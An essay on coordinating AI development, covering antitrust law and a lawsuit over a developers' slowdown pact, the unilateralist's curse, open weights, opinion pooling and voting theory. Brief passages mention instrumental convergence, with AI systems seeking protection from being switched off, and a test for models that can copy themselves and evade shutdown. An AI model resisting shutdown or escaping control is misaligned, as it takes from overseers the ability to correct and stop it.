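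The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, gives joint research ventures some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge these ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a venture in time owe only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose an antitrust suit over it. Two developers could use the act to study together how to detect deception in their models. However, the act generally does not protect a promise to limit the research each company does outside the venture, and an agreement on the pace of AI development would require such a promise.

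Companies can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would currently challenge a proposed plan. In July 2020 the department told several drug companies that it would not object if they shared information about manufacturing capacity for Covid-19 antibody treatments. Such a letter does not prevent a customer from suing.

Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. Two developers that slowed down only in response to each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, would probably not break it. But it can be hard to tell whether companies have agreed, as a case about memory chips in the Northern District of California shows. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron said that they had each cut production independently, and that competitors in a concentrated market naturally watch each other "like hawks". In November 2026 Judge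 Noël Wise let the case continue, writing that the plaintiffs had described something more like "hawks flying in formation" (The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead*). She did not find that the companies had colluded. AI developers that slow down in parallel may likewise have to defend themselves in court for years, even if they have no agreement.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

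Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in the same federal district. They allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products and demand triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint describes an agreement made entirely in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance, and cites no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

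Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

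They also say that the companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*. Yet their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. His clients accept that AI development should slow down, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they call the companies' plan a shortcut that replaces each company's accountability with collective restraint.

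The companies have several possible defences. Agreeing with a rival's opinion is different from promising the rival something. The only specific measure Altman accepted in his first reply was outside evaluators, who do not limit output. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, and there is little sign that development slowed. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated in the autumn that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Such evidence may be the companies' best defence in court, but it may also be the best support for sceptics who say that pacing has not begun. Lehane's statement is more of a problem for the defence because it concerns actual joint work.

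The court has not yet decided whether there was an agreement. In October SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and take it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By mid-November a judge had refused to let the company separate its part (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling is procedural and does not indicate who will win.

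### Safety as a cover for profit

Critics suspect that established companies want safety rules to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories can afford its fixed costs but that the many small companies with custom models cannot (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios). Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $20 million audit would take 0.04 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 40 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The administration also called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

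Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere but that commercial interests matter too. He calls the big developers vulnerable. In September Mozilla estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones (Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further than von Thun and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

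Industries have abused safety and environmental cooperation before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust fumes to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In the 1980s makers of steel electrical conduit paid for some 230 new members to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the scheme as lobbying protected from antitrust law.

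These precedents justify suspicion, but a financial motive does not show that the danger is small. It is more useful to look at which companies a restriction would bind. If only the leaders slowed down, open-weight developers four months behind would catch up, so a voluntary pause is a poor way to protect a monopoly. A law that imposed the same paperwork on every small developer would protect a monopoly much better. An agreement among all the large companies could still raise their profits by letting them spend less on new models while charging customers the same prices.

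Sacks had also challenged the companies in September to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show their call was insincere. Anthropic's delay partly meets that challenge. If the companies had met it by agreeing with each other on how much to slow down, they would have strengthened the plaintiffs' case.

### What legal uncertainty may prevent

The law could also discourage cooperation that would benefit nearly everyone. Suppose that 50 million subscribers claim that a safety agreement cost each of them $1 a month for a year. Triple damages on the claimed loss of $600 million would be $1.8 billion, and the subscribers could collect all of it from any one defendant. A company with a 10 per cent chance of losing and paying the full amount would face an expected cost of $180 million. Its lawyers might therefore advise against even a harmless meeting with competitors.

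There is little evidence of how often this happens. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to Lehane, three leading developers were working together in 2026 without an exemption. Fear of the law has evidently not stopped all cooperation. It may have kept companies from discussing the most useful subjects, such as how much computing power each will use next, but a cartel would want to discuss those subjects too.

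### Four possible remedies

**Agency guidance** would be the quickest remedy. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC published a statement that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law, and the agencies could say the same about AI incidents and safety tests. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would be useful. One wanted prompt business review letters. Another warned that *Professional Engineers* may prevent agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition at all. The Chamber, a business lobby, quotes only seven answers and does not name the experts, so the survey is better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many experts hold each view.

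Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports. It would help less with an agreement on the pace of development, because private plaintiffs could still sue, and an administration that speaks of "moat-digging" is unlikely to approve a joint slowdown.

Congress could stop private lawsuits by passing a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Senators sought to add one for AI companies to the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, as *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September, but by early December Congress had passed no new AI law. Congress could limit an exemption to named subjects such as dangerous capabilities, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, require a government official to attend and set an expiry date. One model is the Defense Production Act, under which officials supervised a 2020 agreement among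 companies that supplied medical equipment for the pandemic.

An exemption could also help with the commitment problem. Courts will generally not enforce a promise that violates antitrust law, but they could enforce one that Congress had exempted. In the opening example, a contractual penalty of more than 1 would make racing alone worth less than the 4 a careful company gets, so a company would do best to be careful if it expected the same of others. But the contract would bind only the companies that signed it. Several of the Chamber's experts also feared that Congress would write a poor exemption or that companies would misuse it.

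A standards body could write checkpoints like those Holland & Knight describes, under which a model that can attack computers on its own must pass certain alignment tests before its developer continues. Each company would slow down only if its own model failed, not because companies had agreed on a speed. This ties the delay to evidence and looks less like a restriction of output. Congress has reduced the damages that a standards body itself may owe, but not those that participating companies may owe. The steel manufacturers' packed meeting shows why independent experts should control the votes. A standard would also need somebody to enforce it, since a company that failed the test could otherwise ignore the result.

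**Direct regulation** removes the need for an agreement, because each company obeys the government instead of making promises to its competitors. It also binds companies that would never have volunteered. One of the Chamber's experts preferred it for this reason, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the right incentives. Amodei also now says that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. Sacks's objection about small companies is strongest against rules for all developers, and much weaker against rules that apply only to the most expensive models. But small models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, so exempting small developers could leave some dangerous models unregulated.

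American law cannot bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead, which he estimates is rarely more than six to 12 months. Under any of the four remedies, companies could slow down by that much, but a longer slowdown would require an agreement between governments.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the main bills in Congress that would regulate frontier developers directly. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders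 and Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists. The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers and operators liable when their agents hack into computers.

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, and some Republicans also want rules. But Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

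## The unilateralist's curse and the pooling of risk estimates

Fines, treaties and antitrust exemptions change what developers gain or lose by racing. They do little when developers want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. In the opening section, one public-spirited company put the chance of a serious accident at one in a thousand, and another put it at one in twenty. The more optimistic company released its system and so made the decision for both.

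Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem and gave it a simple model in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each of *N* actors can take some action alone, and the action has the same value *V* for the world whoever takes it. The actors care only about the common good, but none of them knows *V*. Each estimates *V* with a random error that averages zero, and acts if the estimate is positive.

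Let *V* be −1, so that nobody should act, and let the errors be independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly favours the action if its error is above 1, which has a probability *p* of 16 per cent. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ,

or 58 per cent with five actors and 82 per cent with ten. The highest estimate decides, and on average the highest of five exceeds the true value by about 1.2. Bidders at auctions have the same trouble, since whoever wins has often overestimated what the item is worth.

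Wrongly holding back does little harm. If *V* is +1, a single actor makes this mistake 16 per cent of the time, but at least one of five actors will almost certainly act. Other actors therefore correct one actor's excessive caution, but not its excessive optimism.

If the five vote and follow the majority, the chance of taking the harmful action falls to 3 per cent, provided their errors are independent.

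| Errors of the five actors | At least one favours the harmful action | A majority favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 3% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between any two | 41% | 11% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% |

Actors who share all their errors behave like one actor, which makes unilateral action less dangerous but removes the benefit of voting. AI developers read the same research and use many of the same tests, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

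### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy. Under this principle, an actor in this situation who cares about the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's tendency to act too often. They describe three ways of doing this.

The actors can share their evidence. If the five in the example average their estimates and act on the result, the chance of a mistake is only about 1 per cent. But they may not know who the others are, they may still disagree after talking, and in some cases somebody ought to keep the information itself secret.

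An actor can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its choice matters only if nobody else acts, so it should estimate the action's value on the assumption that all the others have decided against it. Suppose the true values of possible actions vary around zero as widely as the errors in estimating them. Then each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above about 1. This rule cuts the chance that at least one of them takes the harmful action from 50 per cent to 9 per cent, while the chance that somebody takes an action worth +1 falls only from nearly 100 per cent to 94 per cent.

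*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people often forget that the curse afflicts only actors who ignore what the others' choices imply. In its model, a paper is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each scientist who could write it has a private impression of which it is. Suppose there are 15 scientists, each with a 75 per cent chance of being right. If they all follow their own impressions and the paper is harmful, there is a 99 per cent chance that someone writes it. A scientist who knows that the others follow this rule should stay silent even if his impression is good, because his choice matters only if the other 14 all had bad impressions. But if everyone stays silent for that reason, he learns nothing from the others' silence and should trust his own impression.

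The post finds an equilibrium between these extremes, in which a scientist with a good impression writes the paper about 15 per cent of the time. By its formulas, a harmful paper then appears 43 per cent of the time, and a beneficial one fails to appear 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, which makes it much more reliable than this kind of private reasoning.

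The third way is for actors to keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would cut the risk in the example from 58 to 16 per cent. More sensibly, actors could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, imagine how a vote would go.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have acquired the means but didn't because they judged the action harmful. A vote among frontier developers would have this defect, because researchers who refuse to build frontier systems would have no say.

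### Open model weights

According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, each developer decides for itself, without shared standards, whether to publish its models' weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model close to the American frontier, prompted a public dispute about such decisions. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Microsoft and Meta also signed, argued that open models help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic that the opposite was at least as likely. He feared that a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years. Both sides accept that a developer cannot recall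 weights after releasing them.

This looks like the model of the unilateralist's curse, with two estimates of the same irreversible action. However, an actor who corrects for the curse has to treat other people's restraint as evidence that they think the action is harmful. A company that charges for access to its models has a commercial reason to keep the weights closed, so its restraint is weak evidence of danger. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, because it sells the chips they run on.

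The value of a release also depends on what substitutes people can get. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by letting attackers and defenders look for substitutes while a developer withholds its model. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find one, and ordinary defenders take 1.43. After one year, a sophisticated attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having found a substitute and an ordinary defender has a 50 per cent chance, so a release would add more to the defender's capabilities than to the attacker's. But amateur attackers, who would probably find no substitute, would gain almost the whole capability. Commey compares four policies, from access through the developer's own servers to release with hardly any restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The acquisition times are also assumptions, so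 the model shows what a developer would need to measure before deciding.

Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to use the results to decide whether a model can be released. In the five-actor example, tests that halved the size of everyone's errors would cut the chance of a harmful release from 58 to 11 per cent without any vote. But if every developer relied on the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistake.

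### Dangerous research

Microsoft researchers found that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite toxins such as ricin so that the screening software of DNA-synthesis companies missed them. They spent ten months working in secret with other organisations on a fix. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they then asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts how much to publish. Some urged full openness and others urged restraint. The researchers published a paper in *Science* in October 2025 but gave the sensitive data and code to a nonprofit, whose expert committee decides who may see them. This arrangement didn't require the people consulted to agree, because the committee took over the decision. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal to control access to biological AI tools in a similar way.

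The arrangement was possible because the researchers controlled their own results. Secrets are harder to keep when many people can find them independently. Until the late 1970s, only a few governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether creating horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in a laboratory was a case of the curse. If each of 100 scientists has a 1 per cent chance of going ahead with an experiment that all should avoid, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will.

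Scientists are trying to agree in advance on whether to create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at a 2025 conference signed a statement opposing its creation unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that further progress could lower the cost and so allow more people to try. In the model, this would increase *N*, and an agreement among today's few capable laboratories would provide less protection each year.

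### Whistleblowers and other dissenters

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with the same access presumably thought a leak would do harm, so Ellsberg would have stayed silent if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers published. A commenter on the online post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues more simply that most of those who stayed silent had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was not an impartial judgement about the common good. Employees of an AI company who own its shares are in a similar position.

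Verification sometimes depends on people who act alone. The chance that at least one employee will expose a secret project follows the same formula as the curse, but here a large *N* is useful. If each employee waited for most colleagues to agree, hardly any secret projects would come to light. Confidential reports to a regulator are a reasonable compromise, because the regulator can check a claim before anyone makes a secret public, which can't be undone.

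The same post also objects more broadly that a general principle of conformity would slow progress and add to the pressure on dissenters, who already face ridicule, lost promotions and sometimes prison. It lists people who did good by defying those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false.

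Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may support the dissenters. They reply that people remember the successes better, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference. Neither reply shows that people in a given field are too willing to act alone today. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a way to judge whether they are. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new malaria drug does little damage, because years of trials will expose the mistake. The curse matters where no later check catches errors, which Armstrong thinks is most likely with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three.

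When any one party can block an action, the curse instead causes good actions to be blocked too often. *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse* gives the example of a board of reviewers who can each veto a publication. If an action is worth +1 and there are five reviewers, all five will approve it only 42 per cent of the time. A treaty that every signatory must ratify has the same weakness.

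A veto may still be the better rule when allowing a harmful release is much worse than blocking a beneficial one. Suppose harmful and beneficial releases are equally common, and each reviewer judges either kind correctly 84 per cent of the time. A majority vote of five reviewers misjudges 3 per cent of each kind. If any one of the five can veto a release, almost no harmful releases get through, but 58 per cent of beneficial ones are blocked. The veto does better overall if a harmful release does more than about 18 times as much damage as a beneficial one does good. A release that might cause an existential catastrophe easily meets this condition, though an ordinary product rarely does.

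### When majorities are right

The case for voting on facts goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If members are right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time in a group of three, about 75 per cent in a group of 11, and about 98 per cent in a group of 101. If members are right only 40 per cent of the time, larger groups are less accurate, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

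Correlated errors limit how much a group gains from adding members. Suppose that on half of all questions, every member repeats the same report, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and that on the rest, members judge independently with the same accuracy. A majority vote of 101 members is then right 79 per cent of the time, and adding members cannot raise this above 80 per cent. Similarly, if the errors in any two members' numerical estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand estimates is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones. A panel on AI risk therefore gains more from a few members who have different evidence than from many who follow the same debate.

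Discussion can spread good arguments, but it can also make members' errors more alike. Yang and Sandberg report effects in both directions in their review of experiments and conclude that groups rarely do well if most members blindly follow others. A panel can keep some of the benefit of independent judgment by having its members write down their estimates before they talk.

### The discursive dilemma

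A safety board often has to judge several connected questions, and majority votes on them can produce contradictory answers. Suppose a company will withhold a model only if the model is dangerous and its safeguards fail. Three board members judge as follows.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Do the safeguards fail? | Withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
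| Member C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are consistent, but the board as a whole holds that the model is dangerous, that the safeguards fail, and that it should release the model anyway. This is called the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that a voting procedure will sometimes give incomplete or inconsistent answers if it accepts any consistent opinions, counts all members equally and treats all questions alike.

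The board can vote on the two premises and accept the conclusion that follows, or vote only on the conclusion. Suppose each member is right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, independently. If the model is dangerous and its safeguards fail, the board withholds it 61 per cent of the time when it votes on the premises and 49 per cent when it votes on the conclusion. If the model is dangerous but the safeguards work, the board wrongly withholds it 17 per cent of the time with the first method and 11 per cent with the second. Voting on the premises therefore catches more real dangers but also raises more false alarms. Members can also manipulate a vote on the premises. Member B, who wants the model released, could get his way by pretending to think it harmless.

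### Two ways to combine probabilities

Yes-or-no votes don't record how sure each member is. Boards can instead combine members' probabilities, which philosophers call opinion pooling. The simplest method is to average them. For the two companies in the opening section, with estimates of 0.1 and 5 per cent, this gives 2.55 per cent.

Geometric pooling works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. With two equally weighted members,

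pooled odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂).

The companies' odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 19. The pooled odds are about 1 to 138, which is a probability of 0.7 per cent. If the companies had agreed to delay any release with a risk above 1 per cent, they would delay under the first method and release under the second.

Neither method is right in every case. Geometric pooling handles new evidence better because the result is the same whether the companies update their estimates before or after pooling them. Suppose the model fails a test that dangerous models are ten times as likely to fail as safe ones. If each company first updates its own estimate, the average is 17.7 per cent, but if they update their earlier average, the result is 20.7 per cent. Geometric pooling gives 6.8 per cent either way. But it also lets one very confident optimist dominate. If the first company had said one in a million, the geometric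 pool would have fallen to 0.02 per cent, while the average would still have been 2.5 per cent. A member who says zero forces the geometric pool to zero, overriding the other members' caution.

Both methods can also give estimates that are too close to 50 per cent. If two forecasters start from even odds, find separate evidence and each arrive at 70 per cent, both methods give 70, though the combined evidence supports 84. Another commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock recommends moving to a more extreme probability when forecasters agree despite usually holding different views. This is a mistake if they agree because they have read the same things.

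### How far apart the estimates are

A body that had to set a limit on AI risk would face estimates much further apart than those of the two companies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median researcher put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5 per cent, while the mean was about three times as high. The answers on timing depended heavily on the wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it did not give an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation until 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so part of the spread comes from how hard they are to answer and would remain even if everyone had the same evidence.

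The US-based Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether debate narrows disagreement. In a tournament it ran in 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, debated for months and had financial incentives to persuade one another. At the end, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A second project brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views for eight weeks. The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent among those concerned about AI and rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics.

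Averaging those two final estimates gives 10 per cent, and pooling them geometrically gives 1.7 per cent. A body that acted only on risks above 5 per cent would therefore act on the average but not on the geometric result. If a precaution removed the whole risk, the concerned group's estimate would justify spending about 170 times as much on it as the sceptics' estimate.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer; superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3 per cent, and experts at 8.6 per cent. But people's accuracy on short-term questions had no clear connection with their views on long-term risk, so the results give little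 reason to adopt either group's estimate of extinction risk. The first results from the institute's larger expert panel, published in November 2025, showed few differences between superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of AI progress, though individual experts still disagreed widely.

Some of the disagreement may come from arguments that people have never heard. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Explaining such arguments could change some minds, but it evidently didn't settle the matter in the eight-week project, where both sides knew the arguments well. The two groups were closer on the wider question of whether humanity would face extinction or another very bad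 outcome within a thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance and the concerned group 40. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI could become powerful enough to cause such an outcome.

Companies that disagree in this way can still agree on a rule. A company that doubts AI will soon be able to copy itself and evade shutdown expects to give up little by promising to stop training when a model passes a test of those abilities, while a worried company gains a great deal from the same promise. The two would still need to agree on the test and on how much risk is acceptable once a model passes it. The acceptable level of risk depends partly on values, which pooling estimates cannot settle.

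## What voting rules can and cannot do when values differ

Most groups settle disagreements about values by voting. Social choice theory studies procedures, called social choice rules, that turn individuals' preferences into a group decision or ranking. Its most famous results show limits that apply to all such rules.

Suppose a world assembly has three blocs of equal size and three options for a powerful new kind of AI: pause its development (P), release it under licence (L) or release it freely (F).

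| Bloc | Ranking | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | P, L, F | Fears a catastrophe above all |
| Licence | L, F, P | Wants the benefits soon, preferably with oversight |
| Free release | F, P, L | Fears that licences would leave a few companies and governments in control |

The pause and free-release blocs prefer P to L, so P beats L by two to one. L beats F and F beats P by the same margin. Each bloc has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so every option loses to another. Condorcet described such cycles in the same work as his jury theorem.

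In a cycle, whoever sets the agenda decides the outcome, because the option held back until the last vote wins. If the assembly first votes between P and L and then puts the winner against F, F wins. If it starts with L and F, P wins, and if it starts with F and P, L wins.

With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 6 per cent) produce a cycle. If all combinations are equally likely, cycles become more likely as the number of voters and options grows. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that even small systematic departures from this assumption can make cycles much rarer.

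### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings avoids such trouble. He set five conditions, here in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer whatever rankings people have.
- Ordering: the answer ranks all the options, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
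- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are at least three options. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except ordering.

The rankings of the three blocs show why the conditions conflict. Suppose the pause and licence blocs always get their way when they agree. Both prefer L to F, so the group does too. If the group also ranks P above F, the pause bloc has overruled the other two. If the group instead ranks F at least as high as P, it must rank L above P, and the licence bloc has overruled the other two. By independence, the bloc that prevailed would do so again on the same pair whatever anyone thought of the remaining option, and a further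 step extends its power to every pair. By the Pareto condition, the whole population always gets its way when it agrees. The argument can therefore start with everyone and keep splitting the powerful group until only one person is left, who is a dictator.

Most voting rules in use violate independence, and they can elect different winners from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A-B-C, four A-C-B, nine B-C-A, four C-A-B and two C-B-A. The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Majorities also prefer B to C and C to A, which creates a cycle. The ranked pairs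 method ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, A's over B, and elects B.

### Strategic voting

People may also vote dishonestly. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 separately proved that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one voter always decides the winner or a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

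Suppose the assembly votes first between P and L. If everyone votes honestly, P wins and then loses to F, the pause bloc's worst outcome. The pause bloc can get a better result by voting against P, its favourite, in the first round, because L then goes through and beats F. Such tactics require knowing how others will vote, and a few large states are much more likely to know this than millions of strangers with secret ballots.

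### Ways out and their price

Majority voting works if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options fit on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of such voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. On a line from strict to permissive (P, L, F), the pause and licence blocs fit this pattern, but the free-release bloc doesn't, because it ranks the middle option last. If it ranked L second, L would beat both P and F. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no order makes all three rankings of a Condorcet cycle single-peaked, so rearranging the line doesn't help.

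Discussion might help. The Stanford entry cites experiments in which people's rankings before and after deliberation were consistent with a move towards single-peakedness. But a dispute about AI may concern both how fast to go and who should be in control, and a single line cannot represent both.

Another way out is to measure how strongly people feel. John Harsanyi considered people who rank gambles by expected utility, the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability. He proved in 1955 that if the group ranks gambles in this way too, and is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

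*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ.

The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be, and they can decide the result.

| | P | L | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause bloc's utility | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Licence bloc's utility | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Free-release bloc's utility | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total with equal weights | 12 | **18** | 13 |
| Total if the free-release bloc counts double | 14 | 18 | **23** |
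| Total if the pause bloc counts five times | **52** | 50 | 13 |

A person's choices can show how much better they think P is than L, relative to F, but not whether their 10 represents as strong a preference as someone else's. Arrow thought such comparisons between people were meaningless. An assembly could give everyone the same scale from 0 to 10, but this would reward exaggeration and count one person's lost business opportunity as heavily as another's fear of death.

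Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that people agree on the probabilities. The Stanford entry describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Two AI developers could both favour a race for the same reason. A group therefore has reason to agree on the probabilities before it counts preferences, even when everyone wants the same thing.

In approval voting, people vote for as many options as they find acceptable, and the option with the most votes wins. It is simple, and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the ballots aren't rankings. But even when voters' rankings stay the same, the result depends on how many options each voter approves. If only the pause bloc also approves its second choice, L wins. If only the licence bloc does so, F wins, and if only the free-release bloc does, P wins.

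Finally, the assembly could draw one ballot at random and follow it. Nobody could gain by lying, and each option in the example would have a one-third chance. This is reasonable for a choice a group makes thousands of times, since each view then wins about as often as its share of the voters. For a single irreversible decision it could be disastrous, because a reckless 5 per cent of voters would have a 5 per cent chance of deciding for everyone.

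### Who would decide for the world

In the United Nations General Assembly, India and Tuvalu have one vote each, though India has more than 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu about 10,000. Most of the Assembly's resolutions are not binding. The Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a substantive resolution. Similar vetoes appear in voting theory, where Gibbard showed in 1969 that slightly relaxing Arrow's ordering condition allows only oligarchies as additional rules, in which each member of some group has a veto. A council with such vetoes cannot restrain the United States or China unless both agree, and theirs is the restraint that matters most for reducing risk from advanced AI.

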